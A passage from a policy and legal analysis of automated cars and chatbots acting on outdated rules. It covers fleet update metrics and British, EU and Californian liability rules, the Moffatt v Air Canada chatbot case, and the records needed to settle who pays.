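Operators should track the gap for each agent, the share of agents on the current version, the number of open discrepancies, and how long corrections take. They should calculate these separately for important rule changes, because an average over thousands of rules can hide one dangerous failure.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles. Thirty days after a limit changes, 900 have switched to the new limit on time, 60 have switched ten days late, and 40 still have the old limit.

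| Measure | Correct figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.8 days so far, from (60 × 10 + 40 × 30) ÷ 1,000 | It is only 0.6 days if the operator leaves out the 40 vehicles that haven't switched |
| Longest gap | 30 days and rising | An average conceals it |
| Share on the current version | 96% | It is 100% of the vehicles that replied if the other 40 are offline |

The operator should also count the trips made at the wrong limit, because a vehicle that stays in a garage all month makes none. The operator still has to update that vehicle before anyone uses it again.

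The number of open discrepancies is also hard to interpret on its own. Ten reports opened yesterday are less worrying than one about a school street that has been unresolved for six months. A sudden fall in new reports may mean that the data have improved, or that the vehicles have stopped sending reports. Dividing the number of new reports by the number of trips helps to distinguish better data from a month with fewer trips. The operator can also plant a known error in a test vehicle to check that a report still gets through.

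The operator should measure time to correction from the first report of an error until the last affected agent applies the right rule. Stopping the measurement when someone edits the database leaves out the time it takes to install the correction on the agents. The operator should also record how long the agents were wrong before anyone reported it. National Highways took about nine months from the first warning to stop sending the unreliable evidence to the police, but its cameras had been making the errors since at least 2021.

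## Who pays when an agent acts on an old rule

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian on Mill Road on 10 July, nine days after the limit fell from 40 to 30 mph. The car was driving itself at 40 because a typing error at the council had left its stored rules unchanged. The law has to settle whom to punish for the speeding, who must compensate the pedestrian, and whether the payer can recover the money from someone else. A regulator might fine the developer and an insurer might pay the pedestrian, even though the council made the error.

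The outdated limit must also have made a difference. If the car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 32 metres from 40. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a car doing 30 stops in time, but a car doing 40 hits them at about 22 mph. At 10 metres, the car hits them either way, at about 26 mph if it was doing 30 and 39 mph if it was doing 40. The old limit didn't cause that second collision, but it almost certainly made the injuries worse, and lawyers will dispute by how much.

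### Penalties for breaking the new rule

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car driving itself commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Officials must assume that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary driver's state of mind. Speeding doesn't require intent, so a car doing 40 in a 30 limit commits an infraction even if every official source gave the limit as 40. But if a court couldn't convict a human because an unlit road had no signs, the car hasn't committed an infraction either.

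The person in the driving seat is not liable for offences that result from how the car drives itself. This protection doesn't cover unpaid tolls and charges, or parking offences if the person gets out and leaves the car illegally parked. If a council turns an ordinary bay into a loading bay and the car's data don't include the change, the person who leaves the car there gets the ticket.

For the company that answers for the car, the Act provides three sanctions:

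- A compliance notice orders it to take steps against similar infractions.
- A redress notice orders it to put right, or pay for, any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users.
- A monetary penalty goes to the government, up to a maximum that ministers must set and may tie to turnover.

These sanctions are not yet in force, and the minister can choose not to use any of them. A penalty can grow daily only for a continuing breach of the company's regulatory requirements or a failure to obey an earlier notice, and the daily amount starts the day after the penalty notice. A fleet that used the wrong limit for 25 days and corrected it before anyone issued a notice would owe no daily amount. The Act exempts the company if the infraction was wholly due to a licensed operator's failure to meet its own requirements, but it has no such exception for mistakes by a council or a map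 maker.

Since 1 July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue its manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, because an ordinary ticket needs a human driver. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the California DMV within 72 hours. The notice could put the manufacturer's permit at risk, though it is not itself a fine.

As in Britain, police can issue the notice whatever the reason for the car's mistake, although the DMV could take the reason into account afterwards. Several notices from one street in the week after a change would also be a good sign that the fleet has an outdated map. There appear to be no public figures on how many notices police have issued, or how many involved a recently changed rule.

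### In Britain, the insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate people for accidents the vehicle causes while driving itself, so the injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the regulator or find out who caused the delay. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains.

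The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets a policy exclude the insured person's own injuries and losses if the accident was a direct result of failing to install software updates that the person knew, or should have known, were safety-critical. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can recover the money from the insured person to the extent the policy provides.

It is unclear whether a new speed limit counts as a safety-critical update. The 2018 Act refers to updates to the vehicle's software, and counts one as safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. A court might decide that map data aren't software, although the UN regulation on vehicle updates explicitly treats data as software. One wrong limit on one street may not make the car unsafe to use, but a missing file that corrects several hundred limits might. Insurers can't resolve the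 doubt by writing a broader exclusion, because the Act allows only the exclusions it lists.

The law firm Mills & Reeve pointed out in 2018 that responsibility for updates becomes harder to assign when people share vehicles. A robotaxi passenger cannot install updates and could hardly know that one was missing, so in practice the fleet company will have to install them.

An insurer may also struggle to recover its money from the manufacturer. Great Britain's product liability law still follows a 1985 EU directive, under which a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the product. That defence fits well if a car was sold in May with a correct map and the limit changed in July. The insurer would then have to prove negligence. Northern Ireland, however, has to adopt the EU's replacement for that directive, according to CMS's *Transposition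 Time*.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though courts must sometimes presume the defect or the link.

The directive now treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. But it does treat a digital service as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that service, and gives "the continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system" as an example. A feed of speed limits should therefore count as a component of an automated car, even though speed limits are information,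 at least if the car needs the feed to drive itself.

Manufacturers stay responsible for what they still control, which includes any product they can update, directly or through another company. They also answer for another company's service if they authorised it or presented it as part of the product. Recommending a brand or making a connection technically possible isn't enough to make them responsible. A carmaker is therefore responsible for the map it builds into the dashboard but probably not for a navigation app on the driver's phone.

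Under the old law, a manufacturer has a strong defence against liability for an outdated map, because it can argue that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive keeps that defence, but not for defects that come from software or a connected service still under the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The directive's introduction discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, so a carmaker might argue that the last category doesn't cover speed limits, but it would still have to explain why the map data weren't a connected service.

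The claimant must first prove that the car was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The release of a better version isn't enough to prove this. Because automated cars have to obey local traffic law, a claimant has a strong argument when one drives at 40 past a 30 sign. The argument is weaker if the council announced the new limit only an hour earlier and hadn't yet put up any signs.

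Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, and ordinary updates don't restart that period. EU rules on intelligent speed assistance require carmakers to offer map updates for 14 years. During roughly the last four of those years, a carmaker would still have to offer updates but would generally face no claim under the directive for an outdated map.

The directive applies only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The 2024 text put the cutoff at after 9 December, but the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. A legal agent that stored only the original text would still give the wrong date.

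Cars already on the road stay under the old liability rules, even if they receive new map data in 2027. A software update can legally make an old car a new product, but only if it changes the car substantially, and a new speed limit doesn't. For years, two people hit on the same street by cars with the same outdated map could have different rights because the cars fall under different liability rules.

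### Several countries will miss the deadline

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany's Bundestag passed its product liability bill in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the German rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, 23 days late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament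 by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

When a country is late in adopting a directive, people normally can't sue a private company under it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and an injured person may be able to sue the state for missing the deadline. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing the carmaker under national law.

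### Four collisions on Mill Road

The result depends partly on where the delay or error occurred. In the table below, the British column starts after the insurer has paid the pedestrian. The European column covers the same collision if it happened in a member state that has adopted the directive and involved a car sold after 8 December 2026.

| What went wrong | Britain: who may have to repay the insurer | European Union: the claim under the directive |
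|---|---|---|
| The council's data gave 40 instead of 30 | The manufacturer or the council, but the law is unsettled | The manufacturer probably pays, and national law decides whether it can recover from the council |
| The map maker released the change late | The manufacturer or the map maker, depending on who was negligent | The pedestrian can claim the full amount from either company |
| The manufacturer installed the change late | The manufacturer, if the insurer proves negligence | The manufacturer pays and can't argue that the defect arose after the sale |
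| The owner refused the update | The owner, if the update was safety-critical and the policy allows recovery | The manufacturer may escape if installation was beyond its control |

A map maker that publishes a change late may not have broken its contract. If the contract promises monthly releases and the change to Mill Road came out after 11 days, the map maker did what it agreed to do, and the manufacturer chose updates that were too slow for the job. The directive also lets a small software company agree with a manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer won't recover the cost of a claim from it. A carmaker that buys maps from a start-up on those terms would bear the whole cost. The agreement doesn't affect the pedestrian, who can still sue either company.

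If the manufacturer was late, a British court would have to decide whether 14 days was a reasonable time for installation. Taking that long would be hard to defend if the council gave a month's notice and other fleets were ready by 1 July. It would be easier to defend if the council made the order and started the new limit on the same day. Under the directive, liability doesn't depend on the manufacturer's care, though the lack of notice could still affect what safety the public was entitled to expect.

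An owner who refuses an update could also face prosecution. The 2024 Act makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when the self-driving feature came on. A dashboard warning not to use the feature without the update would make it much easier to prove that the danger was obvious. The company behind the car still risks a sanction for the speeding, since the Act makes no exception for uncooperative owners.

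The directive doesn't hold a manufacturer responsible for a missing update if supplying or installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, and it gives an owner's refusal as an example. But a manufacturer that can switch off the self-driving feature until the owner installs the update has a good deal of control. The pedestrian could also argue that a car designed to keep driving itself on expired rules was defective from the start. The directive gives this argument some support, since it says a product may be defective if losing its internet connection makes it unsafe. If the owner was the person injured, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

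### Whether wrong official data excuse anyone

A manufacturer that followed the council's wrong figure has several possible defences under the directive, but most look weak. One applies if the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. That is hard to argue if the manufacturer chose to use the official data, and nothing in England obliges a developer to follow a D-TRO instead of the sign. The defence would be stronger where EU law requires traffic information companies to use an authority's speed limits once the data are good enough. A map maker forced by that duty to publish a wrong limit could reasonably say that the law had caused the defect.

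It wouldn't help the manufacturer to argue instead that nobody could have discovered the error. That defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and anyone standing beside the road could read the sign. Blaming the council wouldn't help against the pedestrian's claim either, because under the directive someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

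British penalties leave more room for the argument, because the minister can decide not to impose one and a company that loses its authorisation can appeal on the ground that the decision was unreasonable. The 2024 Act also has one true reliance rule. If ministers change or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation and a user couldn't reasonably be expected to know, the law treats that user as if nothing had changed. Parliament evidently thought it unfair to punish users for missing such a change, but it didn't extend the protection to companies.

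It is also doubtful whether the manufacturer or an insurer could sue the council. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council wasn't liable to an injured driver for failing to paint a warning on the road. A council that publishes its data late or not at all could probably rely on similar reasoning. Publishing a wrong number is a positive act, which gives a claimant a better chance, but the court would still ask whether the council had accepted responsibility for the accuracy of data that aren't legally binding. No British court appears to have decided the point.

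The directive is unlikely to help against the council, because it covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and publishing free data as a public duty probably isn't one. American precedent is also discouraging. In *Merrill*, Idaho wheat growers relied on wrong advice from the government corporation's own agent and still lost. But they were claiming insurance money, so a court might treat an injured pedestrian differently.

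### When a chatbot's advice costs someone money

Most mistakes by a benefits or refund agent cost people money without injuring anyone or damaging property. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, though other laws may. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against physical harm with how the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

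The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought his tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

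Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, employees or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

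The tribunal's reasoning would also apply to an online shop whose agent still promises customers 30 days for a refund after the limit has fallen to 14. The shop chose the new limit and the date it took effect, so it would struggle to explain why its own agent didn't have it. However, the tribunal didn't base its decision on a change in law or policy, and it never established why the chatbot was wrong. Its decisions also don't bind other courts.

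A company has a better excuse if parliament changed the rule. The tribunal required only reasonable care, and a firm that corrected its agent the morning after an unexpected change might meet that standard, but one that waited three months probably wouldn't. No published decision appears to concern a chatbot whose advice was right until a rule changed, so nobody knows how much time a court would allow.

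### What the logs have to show

In all four possible collisions on Mill Road, the car stayed at 40 when it should have slowed to 30. Only the records can show which one occurred.

| Disputed point | Useful record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car driving itself? | The times at which the feature came on and went off | Manufacturer |
| Why did it use 40? | The limit applied, its source, version and expiry date | Manufacturer |
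| Did the camera detect the 30 sign? | The reading, its time and its confidence score | Manufacturer |
| Who was late? | The times of publication, release, download and installation | Council, map maker and manufacturer |
| Did the owner refuse the update? | The offer, the exact warning and the owner's response | Manufacturer |
| Would 30 mph have prevented the injury? | Speed, braking, and the distance at which the car detected the pedestrian | Manufacturer |

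The manufacturer holds nearly all of this evidence and is also the most likely defendant. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case demand the relevant records, and the court can order the manufacturer to present them in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product lacked logging equipment that the law required. In both cases the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

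These rules may not help if the records no longer exist. A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that routinely and lawfully erases its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over. Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Manufacturers should keep the history of rule versions, which takes little space, for the whole ten-year liability period and save the detailed sensor data whenever there is a collision.

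Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the British Act will make it an offence to destroy, suppress or alter safety information to keep accurate information from the authorities. Ministers can also regulate what companies must record and share. They should require companies to record the camera's reading as well as the stored limit, because a log of the stored limit alone would make every error in the official data look like a complete excuse.

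A refund or benefits agent needs a simpler record: the policy version, the as-of date, what the agent told the customer, and what it then did. If the company doesn't keep the agent's exact wording, it can't show that the agent gave the right rule, and a customer with a screenshot will usually win the dispute.

### Strict liability, grace periods and reliance on official data

The case for making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault rests partly on the fact that it can tell which party caused the delay, while the injured person can't. The manufacturer can also spread the cost over every car it sells, and it decides how often its cars update. If it has to pay for collisions on all 10,000 trips at the old limit, it has a reason to shorten the delay even when it isn't negligent. The directive describes liability without fault as "the sole means of adequately addressing" how to share the risks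 of modern technology fairly.

The main objection is that manufacturers then pay for other people's mistakes. A council that bears none of the cost has less reason to check its data, and a small developer may not survive a large claim over a mistake it didn't make. European politicians are having a similar argument about AI in general. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with the socialist MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that MEPs were divided over bringing such rules back. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The product liability directive already follows that reasoning for physical injuries. New rules could make more difference for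 people who lose money through an agent's mistake.

A grace period would protect companies for a fixed time after each change. It seems fair when a council orders a new limit that starts the same day, since no fleet with a 14-day installation could comply. But a 14-day grace period would excuse 5,600 of the 10,000 trips, and a company able to update in two days would have no legal reason to do so before the fourteenth day. A grace period makes sense for penalties but not for compensation, because the pedestrian's injuries are just as serious on the third day as on the thirtieth. It should start when the council publishes usable data, so that it can end before the limit changes if the council publishes early, and it shouldn't excuse a car that passes a readable sign.

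The argument for a reliance defence is that the state shouldn't punish a company for relying on the state's own data. Developers without this defence still have to check official records against the written orders, but an unlimited defence would let them ignore their cameras and stop looking for errors. The defence should cover only data that were unexpired and validly signed, and only if the car had no good evidence that they were wrong. On Mill Road, a clear camera reading of 30 would defeat it.

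Even then, the pedestrian should be paid, but reliance should protect the manufacturer from penalties and let it recover the compensation from the public body that made the error. Councils couldn't carry that risk alone, because a single serious injury can cost £2 million, 54 times each English authority's £37,000 grant for digital orders. Councils facing such claims would publish as little as they could, so central government should cover the cost of their errors and charge a council only if it repeatedly fails to correct them.
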